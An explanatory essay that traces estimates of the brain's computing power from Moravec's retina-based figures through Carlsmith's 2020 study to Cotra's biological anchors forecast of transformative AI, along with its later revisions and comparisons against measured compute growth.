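# From Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power to Cotra's biological anchors forecast

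## What did Moravec estimate, and how did his figure reach Cotra's report?

People who forecast when artificial intelligence will match human abilities have little data, so some have started from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. In the 1970s Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began to estimate how fast a computer must be to do the brain's work. He then extended the historical trend in computer prices to see when such a machine would become affordable. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), circulated a long draft report titled "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors". TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra also uses a figure for the brain's computing speed, but she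 asks how much computation it takes to produce a transformative AI and when someone will be able to pay for it.

### Speeds, totals and training

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation. FLOP measure the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measure its speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 10^18 FLOP. Moravec used an older unit of speed, MIPS, or million instructions per second. An instruction differs from a floating-point operation, but the two are close enough for estimates that may be wrong by an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) or more.

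Developers train most current AI models by running them on a huge number of examples and adjusting their internal numbers until the models perform well. They then run the finished model to do useful work, which takes far less computation than training. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the Open Philanthropy researcher Joseph Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition model that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image but took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much, to train. Running compute is the computation per second that a finished model needs, and training compute is the total that went into producing it. Moravec's calculation concerns running compute.

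### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's first attempt compared the number of switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that this gave roughly 10^12 operations per second. By the mid-1980s he had a method he trusted more. He looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers had reproduced in software, counted the instructions the software needed, and scaled that count up to the whole brain.

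The tissue he chose was the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the steps. The optic nerve carries the retina's output along about a million fibres, and each fibre signals a difference in light intensity over space or time in one patch of the image. Moravec treats each signal as the detection of an edge or a movement, so one image amounts to a million detections. The retina seems to process about ten images per second, and robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for a comparable detection. That gives:

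1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

This works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec accepts that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He has in mind efficient programs that need less computation and imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

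Much of the uncertainty comes from scaling up from the retina to the brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec started from the same 10^9 operations per second for the retina but scaled by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13 for the brain. He switched to scaling by volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this change alone raised the figure tenfold.

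Anders Sandberg, who has worked on brain emulation, challenged the switch in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange that the economist Robin Hanson opened. Sandberg objected that the tissues differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. (That smaller ratio would lower the figure for the brain to between 10^12 and 10^13, yet Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure was too low.) He offered a separate estimate from the wiring of the cortex, about 10^16 signalling events per second, or 100 times Moravec's number. Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so computation should track volume. He granted that the retina might be atypical, but could not tell in which direction. Vision is so important that evolution may have packed the retina unusually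 densely, in which case his figure for the brain is too high. But the retina must also be thin and transparent, and tissue without that constraint may do better.

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, which is 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and counted the near-even match as support for his estimate. The support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and the 1/30 is the ratio between the two numbers Moravec wanted to reconcile. If the retina calculation had come out ten times higher, an efficiency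 of 1/300 would have been about as easy to believe.

### From a speed to a date

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, which was already within a factor of a hundred of the brain figure. Moravec did not expect anyone to use them for AI. They cost tens of millions of dollars and were more valuable for other work, and millions of people were available to do human work. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

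Moravec plotted the computing speed that $1,000 had bought in each year since 1900. The curve rose faster than an exponential because the doubling time shrank, from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. In a toy model that he sent to Hanson, a 100-MIPS workstation must become a million times faster to reach 100 million MIPS, which requires 20 doublings. That takes 20 years at one doubling a year, or 30 years at one every 18 months.

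Moravec's estimates and dates moved over the decades as follows.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations | 10^12 | In about ten years, given an Apollo-scale effort costing a few billion dollars |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 | In a $10 million supercomputer before 2010; in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 |
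| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | In a $1,000 computer in the 2020s |
| 2009 | As in 1998 | 10^14 | In a home computer after another 20 or 30 years |

The last row comes from a passage that Grace (2015) quotes in an analysis for the research project AI Impacts. By 2009, Moravec had concluded that reductions in cost and size had slowed since 1990. Home computers then ran at about 10,000 MIPS, leaving a 10,000-fold gap. He still expected robot intelligence to surpass human intelligence "well before 2050".

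Grace also disputes the $1,000 threshold. A computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker on about $50 an hour would be worth around $1 million, so people should start buying such computers at a thousand times the price Moravec assumed, a little over a decade sooner than his threshold implies. She converts his 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and finds that this much computation cost around $3 an hour at 2015 prices. She concludes that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have been under way. It was not, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

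Moravec's hardware forecasts did rather well. In 2004 he could cite a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that had cost about six million dollars and exceeded 10^13 operations per second, several years ahead of the schedule he gave in 1988. By 2020 a single V100, a graphics processor used by AI developers, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. The comparison is loose because the chip reaches that speed only on certain kinds of arithmetic, but it suggests that the price of hardware parity (the point at which a computer matches the estimated speed of a brain) was within a factor of ten of Moravec's target at the start of the decade he had named.

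### Did he promise humanlike AI by 2010?

In the best-known attack on Moravec, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, reads him differently. The work is a dialogue in which an openly imaginary Moravec announces in 1988 that "strong AI" will arrive around 2010. The character derives this date by combining the 10^13 estimate with the projected date of a supercomputer of that speed. Yudkowsky argues that the date does not follow, because computing power is only one of several unknowns that determine when such an AI appears.

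In the comments under Yudkowsky's dialogue, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called the reading of Moravec uncharitable. He traced it to a sentence in *Mind Children* predicting that a supercomputer costing $10 million would be fast enough before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 by 2030. He thought Moravec expected transformative effects some time between those years, with broad error bars. The pseudonymous writer gwern, discussing the 1998 paper, argued that Moravec had dated only the cheap hardware and had not committed to how long researchers would then need to turn it into capable systems. Yudkowsky replied that by 1998 Moravec had had ten more years to watch his earlier prediction look less likely, and may have updated it.

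Moravec's own statements put human-level machines later than 2010, the date that Yudkowsky's character gives. The publisher's description of Moravec (1988), *Mind Children*, puts human equivalence in machines within forty years, or by 2028. Kirkus Reviews quoted him that year as believing that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years", or by 2038. The preface to his next book, *Robot*, which he posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, projects humanlike competence in thousand-dollar computers in another forty years, again about 2038. In 1988 Moravec did give the date 2010, but for a supercomputer that he did not expect AI researchers to get.

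But gwern's defence is also a little too generous, because Moravec did link progress in AI to progress in hardware. Hanson questioned whether AI progress follows computing speed, since many researchers thought their problems were limited by knowledge instead. Moravec answered that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". In the toy model from the same exchange, 1,000 researchers achieve full AI in the year their workstations reach 10^8 MIPS. He expected software to keep up partly because evolution had produced natural intelligence in, by his count, no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, so he assumed that engineers could do it with a feasible amount of trial and error. He also expected much of the software to come from learning. In 1998 he wrote of "decoupling training from use", in which factories would train programs on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's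 own computer, then copy the results into each robot. He did not estimate how much computation that training would take in total.

The fairest summary of his forecast is therefore cheap hardware in the 2020s and humanlike machines by about 2040. Yudkowsky's objection applies to those dates as much as it would to 2010, because they also depend on software roughly keeping pace with hardware.

### Carlsmith's study of the brain

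Carlsmith returned to the question in 2020 because Open Philanthropy wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task the brain can. He summarises the results in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

Carlsmith gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which starts from the brain's parts. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. He thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, a lower rate than many earlier estimates assumed, so about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. He allows between 1 and 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The computation needed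 to model each neuron's "decision" to fire fits within the same range, and he thinks that learning plausibly does too. The brain has other signalling mechanisms, including chemical ones, but most are slower, less precise or less common, and he doubts that they add much to the total. If modelling a neuron faithfully takes a large neural network, as one group's work might suggest, the requirement could rise to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Noise and redundancy among neurons could instead lower the requirement. On balance, he finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger.

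Moravec's approach uses the second, functional method, which starts with a part of the brain whose work a computer can approximate and scales up to the whole. Carlsmith keeps Moravec's estimate of 10^9 calculations per second for the retina but replaces his single scaling factor with a range. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. This gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain, a range that includes Moravec's 10^14.

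Moravec's estimate for the retina is also doubtful, because the retina does more than find edges and movement. It can anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to different lighting. Researchers have since trained deep neural networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells. Carlsmith estimates, with little confidence, that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover a whole retina. That is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and scaling it up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. These networks may use far more computation than the task requires, since nobody has shown that their particular designs are necessary.

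Carlsmith also applies the functional method to the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, by comparing it with image-recognition software. This gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, based on inputs he calls "very made-up". He gives the functional estimates less weight than the mechanistic ones because nobody knows how much computation would fully reproduce what the retina does, and because the retina is a poor sample of the brain, since it is more specialised and less able to change with experience. These reasons would also apply to Moravec's original estimate.

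The two remaining methods do less to settle the figure. The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Under this principle, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, though it could be, because the brain need not work by anything like ordinary FLOP. The communication method compares how much information moves around inside the brain with how much moves around inside computers. Carlsmith mentions two examples, neither of which he had vetted. One suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and the other suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

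He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He distinguishes an amount that is enough from the minimum needed. Counting the bricks in an existing bridge shows how many are enough to build one, but fewer might do. He also warns that having the hardware to run such a system does not mean that anyone is close to creating one.

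### From Carlsmith to Cotra

The documented link between Moravec and Cotra is this study by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith cites "classic analyses" by Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil that forecast AI based on when hardware would match the brain, and he mentions that Cotra's investigation draws on his own analysis. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, cites "Joe's report" for the number of synapses and their firing rates. Her central estimate for the brain is the same 10^15 FLOP/s, and she assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much.

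Moravec's influence on that number is slight. His retina figure is one input to one of Carlsmith's four methods. Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, whose range of 10^13 to 10^17, with 10^15 at its centre, does not depend on that figure. The study also did not begin as a revision of Moravec's estimate. Carlsmith credits it to arguments from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Cotra traces her own report to discussions with Amodei and Christiano. Moravec's 10^14 and the later 10^15 are close mainly because two different methods gave similar answers. That is mildly reassuring about both, though the ranges are so wide that a large disagreement was unlikely.

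Moravec used the figure to find the year when $1,000 would buy a computer as fast as the brain. Cotra uses it to estimate the speed of a finished model, which is the first term in a calculation of what the model costs to train.

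## How does the report turn a brain's computing speed into the cost of training an AI?

The hard part of turning the brain's speed into a training total is choosing a length of time. Cotra does this in six ways, each based on what she calls a biological anchor, a quantity from biology that she uses to estimate training compute. The smallest anchor is the computation a person's brain performs as they grow up. The largest is the computation all animals' nervous systems have performed since neurons evolved. All six estimates are based on the training methods of 2020, and Cotra accounts for later improvements in methods and prices separately.

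### One brain, from birth to age 32

Cotra supposes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. At her central estimate of the brain's speed, that gives:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

This lifetime anchor is the closest of the six to Moravec's approach, because it needs only a brain's speed and a length of time. His 10^14 operations per second would give 10^23 operations. The AI company DeepMind used about that many in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, at a cost of around $1 million. If Moravec's figure was correct and a lifetime of brain activity was the right measure, DeepMind already had enough computation to train something like an adult mind, but AlphaStar could only play StarCraft.

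Cotra raises her own figure by a factor of 1,000, to 10^27, and admits that the size of the increase is somewhat arbitrary. Her main evidence is how much experience existing models need. GPT-3, a language model from the AI company OpenAI, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft, and neither model was close to transformative.

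Cotra allows for a model that computes ten times as fast as the brain, which raises the training total about a hundredfold because larger models also need more data. She also draws on a brief comparison by Christiano, who found that human technologies tend to consume 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thinks a lifetime of learning is more like making a product than running it. Evolution may also have given babies abilities, such as an intuitive grasp of faces or of how objects move, that a model might need extra computation to learn.

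### Ruling out what companies could already afford

Even after the increase, the lifetime anchor leaves a substantial chance that a training run no larger than AlphaStar's would have been enough to produce a transformative model. Cotra finds this hard to believe, because a company that could train such a model for a few million dollars would have done so, or would at least have trained models with a massive economic effect. She sets the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero. She also reduces the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger requirements, and makes no change above 10^27.

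The cut removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, all from below the old median of 10^27. The new median splits the remaining 70% in half, so 35% of the original probability lies above it. Because the distribution is so wide, this moves the median up to about 10^28. The other anchors lose 10% or less of their probability.

This argument only works if companies would have known that the run would succeed. A firm that expected a billion-dollar run to fail had no reason to pay for it, even if it would have worked. So the evidence is good near AlphaStar's level, where developers were already training models and could see the results, but much weaker at a thousand times that level. Cotra's sliding correction reflects this. She told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that she had trouble believing in an unused opportunity costing $1 million, but had no strong view about one costing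 $30 billion.

Cotra also doubts the lifetime anchor because of how much data existing models need. She sees two ways it could be right. A model with a thousandth of the brain's computing speed or less might be enough, provided it could learn from feedback every few seconds. Or researchers might quickly find a way to train a brain-sized model that learns as efficiently as a child. She considers both unlikely. She was not persuaded by people who argued to her that a model given a well-designed curriculum would learn the basics quickly and then take over its own learning.

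### A model ten times as large as the brain

For three of the other anchors, Cotra imagines training a neural network of roughly the brain's size and asks how much data it would need. She starts from a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. In her example, which the research group Epoch AI quotes in its 2022 visual guide to the report, people read three or four words per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that does 1,000 times as much computation per second as the brain but also reads 1,000 times as fast uses the same amount of computation per subjective second.

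The factor of ten combines two adjustments. In the interview with Filan, Cotra explained that a transformative model need not do everything a person can, which might make it ten times smaller than the brain. But human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones, by perhaps a factor of a hundred, so the combined estimate is a model ten times larger than the brain. Both numbers are judgements, and the second depends heavily on which technologies and measures one compares. A camera is bulkier than an eye, records less detail and costs more to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do, but cost far more to make.

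The amount of data depends on the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Cotra notes that typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they process. She expects a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, which roughly matches the rates at which synapses fire and people speak and react. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra settles on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

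### The training formula

Cotra then calculates the training compute as:

Train FLOP = F × H × K P^α

F is the computation per subjective second, here 10^16 FLOP. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience the model needs to get one useful training signal. That much experience counts as one sample. P is the number of parameters, and K P^α is the number of samples needed to train them. Cotra estimates K and α from theory and earlier machine-learning experiments. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many samples.

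She tries the formula on a smaller problem, training a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She assumes that a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's would do, with 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters. Each sample is an hour of play, or 3,600 subjective seconds, and K is 1,700:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

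(As printed, this sum has 10^11 where the number of parameters should be, but her answer matches the line above.) At her optimistic price for 2020, the run would cost $200 million, which she thinks explains why nobody had done it.

For a transformative model with a short horizon, the calculation looks like this:

10^16 FLOP per subjective second × 32 subjective seconds × 3 × 10^13 samples ≈ 10^31 FLOP.

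Cotra gives the first two numbers and the total, which together imply the number of samples, though only as a rough guide. Her totals for longer horizons imply 10^14 and 3 × 10^14 samples, and the constants from the video-game example would give about 6 × 10^14. Each input is a wide probability distribution, so the medians need not multiply exactly.

### How long before the model knows how it did?

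Cotra names H as her biggest source of uncertainty. In her interview with Filan, she gave examples of what might count as one sample. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting a word. A StarCraft program may play for ten minutes before the game is won or lost, and a student may work on a mathematics problem for an hour before looking up the answer. In evolution, an animal lives for years before it is clear whether it has reproduced. In the formula, training compute is proportional to H, so for the same number of samples, moving from feedback every second to feedback every year multiplies the total by about 30 million.

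Cotra divides the possibilities into three ranges, and within each range she treats every factor of ten as equally likely:

- Short horizons run from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (about 17 minutes), with a median of 32 seconds. The median training compute is 10^31 FLOP.
- Medium horizons run from 17 minutes to a million seconds (about 1.7 weeks), with a median of 8.8 hours. The median training compute is 3 × 10^34 FLOP.
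- Long horizons run from 1.7 weeks to a billion seconds (about 32 years), with a median of one year. The median training compute is 10^38 FLOP.

She gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, but this must be a mistake. A range starting at 8.8 hours would have a median of about two months. Starting at 1.7 weeks gives the one-year median she states and makes the range cover three orders of magnitude, as she says each range does.

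Cotra's case for long horizons begins with the fact that people learn new skills from far fewer examples than neural networks need. She thinks a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new jobs or new fields of research about as efficiently as a person. Decades of work had not brought the standard training algorithm close to that. The alternative is meta-learning, in which training produces a model that has its own, better way of learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar for animals, selecting among them over generations that lasted months or years. Telling which of two similar models learns better might take about as long.

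But developers may be able to shorten the wait for feedback. A human supervisor who understands which actions lead to good results later can reward them immediately, as parents praise children for doing homework. A model could also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together to reach a complex decision. Some skills learned on short tasks may extend to longer ones without further training, as the rules of arithmetic extend to larger numbers. And some long-term behaviour is simple enough to learn from a few long examples, so most of the training samples would still be short.

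A real training run would probably mix short and long samples, and their average length depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, which is ten times longer, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody had measurements to show which was more realistic, so the gap of seven orders of magnitude between her short and long medians mostly reflects intuition about how skills transfer. Cotra initially favoured long horizons but ended up very uncertain.

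A single value of H may be too simple. Language models, for example, first learn to predict the next token, with a horizon of one token. Many then train on people's ratings of their answers, which arguably involves a longer horizon. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later discussion of the idea, proposes estimating the compute for each phase separately, though its author had not yet tested this.

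### Starting from genes or from evolution

The genome anchor keeps the model's speed of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but uses far fewer parameters, about 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes of information in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that produce brains, rather than through all possible brains, and researchers might do something similar. With horizons of 1 to 32 years, the median estimate of training compute is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

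Cotra doubts that researchers could soon build such a model, since it would perform millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary networks perform at most about a hundred. She finds it more plausible to use the genome as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training must have a long horizon. But a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by the same logic a model that quickly learns new video games should have cost less than $3 million to train, and nobody had produced one.

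The evolution anchor covers all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumes that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm, that 10^21 of them were alive at any time, and that each performed about 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

Both anchors therefore still need an estimate of how much nervous systems compute. The genome anchor uses the human brain figure directly. The evolution anchor uses a figure for worms that is close to one FLOP per synapse per second, the same rate that gives about 10^15 FLOP per second for the human brain. Cotra told Filan that the brain's speed was the most important number to get right, because it affects every anchor directly or indirectly.

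Cotra gives a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP, or a method needing less computation, would be enough. AlphaStar learned its game with less computation than animals' nervous systems together perform in one second, and developers could presumably avoid some of evolution's waste, such as populations far larger than the search required. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a discussion forum post, questions whether the anchor should be used as an upper limit. Cotra assumes that running the model takes more computation than simulating the world it learns in. This is reasonable for most current training, but harder to defend when training has to stand in for natural selection.

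### Weighing the anchors

Cotra combines the anchors by giving each a probability of being roughly right:

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain to age 32, with upward adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
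| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | Not estimated | 10% |

Cotra treats the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and puts the chance that it, or something requiring less computation, would work at 80%. By her estimate, the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which did not seem obviously wrong to her. She can see how someone might lower the 80% to about a third, for instance if they expect the usual training algorithm to get stuck before it finds a transformative model. She gives the medium horizon the most weight because she expects shortcuts to cut long horizons by two or three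 orders of magnitude more easily than by five or six.

Some summaries give different numbers. Epoch AI's swaps two of the weights, giving 15% to short horizons and 20% to long ones, and puts the medians at 10^32 and 10^37. The weight for short horizons must be 20%, because Cotra assigns a total of 35% to the three anchors that require the least computation. The different medians may come from another version of the draft. When Cotra released the draft in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux".

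The combined distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra told Filan that most of her critics accepted the individual anchors but disputed the weights, some because they thought the lifetime anchor's amount of computation would be enough and others because they thought nothing less than the evolution anchor's would be. When she gave every anchor the same weight, the chance of transformative AI within 30 years stayed about the same, but the chance within five or ten years was quite different. Equal weights would roughly triple the share of the lifetime anchor, the one closest to what companies could already pay for.

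## How did the report arrive at a date, and how has the forecast held up?

To get from training requirements to a date, Cotra estimates the largest training run that anyone could pay for in each year up to 2100. The date depends on how fast computation gets cheaper, how much more companies will spend, and how much computation better methods will save. The probability for a given year is the share of her distribution of training requirements that someone could afford by then. The model therefore estimates when a company could first afford to train a transformative AI, whether or not any company does so.

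### What a company could buy

In 2020 it cost about $1 an hour to rent a V100 graphics processor. Cotra assumed that developers could use a third of its peak speed:

10^14 FLOP/s × 1/3 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, which gives about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, and set a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar quotes her doubts that she had not interviewed any hardware experts and trusted the numbers only until about 2040.

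Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. To estimate later spending, she looked at how much money the largest technology companies could raise. Each held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and could probably borrow about half its market value, which was close to $1 trillion. She concluded that by 2040 a company might spend hundreds of billions on a transformative AI project, including about $100 billion on the final training run. At that rate, spending on the largest training run doubles roughly every two years. She capped this spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a share based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, and let the cap grow by 3% a year.

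### How fast would methods improve?

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) to estimate algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown trained six leading image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best such model of 2012, and counted the FLOP this took. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. They also found that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had doubled in speed about every 13 months for two decades.

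Cotra assumed slower progress than this. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score, so researchers can work directly on improving it. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so any savings would have to come from methods developed for other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She therefore assumed that requirements would halve every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total improvement by 2100, with caps ranging from a hundredfold for the two smallest anchors to 100,000-fold for evolution. She noted that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

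### Where the trends meet

A simplified version of the calculation, which applies the limits abruptly where Cotra phases them in, shows where her dates come from. In 2031 a company would spend $8 billion and get nearly 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Better methods would have lowered the lifetime anchor's median to about 10^27 FLOP by then, so the company would have more than ten times that amount, but only about a fiftieth of the short-horizon median. Nearly all the early probability comes from these two anchors. The medium-horizon median starts at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, falls a thousandfold, and becomes affordable around 2044. By 2100 a company could buy about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, enough for the reduced median of every anchor. It still could not afford the upper ends of the largest anchors, or the requirements above all the anchors, to which Cotra gave 10% probability.

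Cotra's full model gives about a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra gave her own median as 2050.

Moravec extended only the trend in computing prices and kept his budget and target fixed. In Cotra's model, falling prices multiply the amount of training a company can do by 64 between 2025 and 2040. For the medium-horizon anchor, higher spending and better methods each multiply it by about 180. If she had followed Moravec and held the budget at $1 billion and methods at their 2020 level, a company could not have afforded that anchor's median training requirement until about 2090, even if prices could keep falling for that long.

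### Revisions in 2022 and 2023

In August 2022, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040, partly because she had overestimated the price of computation. A newer chip, the A100, was two to three times as powerful as the V100, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed. These changes raised her estimate for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. In the simplified calculation, that increase alone brings the medium-horizon date forward from about 2044 to about 2040. But a fall in technology shares had made her a little less confident that there would be a $1 billion training run by 2025.

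That same year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose entrants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Hadshar put their median forecasts for prices, spending and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model and kept her training requirements. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because the superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. They thought the largest run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was 2.5 times that estimate. The superforecasters' figure was less than a tenth of it, although they made their forecast two years after hers.

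Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, revised the model's structure in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve at a fixed rate, as if only people did the research. Davidson assumed that AI systems would do a growing share of the research before they could do every cognitive task. He measured progress in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Because AI speeds up progress between partial and full automation, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

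### Checking the growth rates

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander asks why the dates still look late. Using Epoch AI's measurements, he finds that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Most of the gap comes from algorithmic progress, which made training about three times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times.

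He takes the comparison from John Crox's *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025), but the post gives somewhat different totals, with growth of about 12-fold a year against 2.5-fold in Davidson's model. Either baseline can fit Cotra's forecast, depending on the period. Her forecast has spending climb steeply until 2025, which gives growth close to 3.6-fold a year. Her rates after 2025 multiply to between 2.3-fold and 2.6-fold.

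| Trend | Cotra's assumption | Superforecasters, 2022 | Epoch AI's measurements, from Crox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years | Halves every 4.1 years | Halves every 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Spending on the largest run | Doubles every 2 years after 2025 | Doubles every 8.4 years | Doubles about every 9 months |
| Computation needed for fixed performance | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years | Halves every 1.6 years | Halves about every 8 months |

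The forecast date depends heavily on the annual growth rate. Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and transformative AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take 30 years at 2.5-fold annual growth, 22 years at 3.6-fold and 12 years at 10.7-fold, so transformative AI would arrive in 2050, 2042 or 2032.

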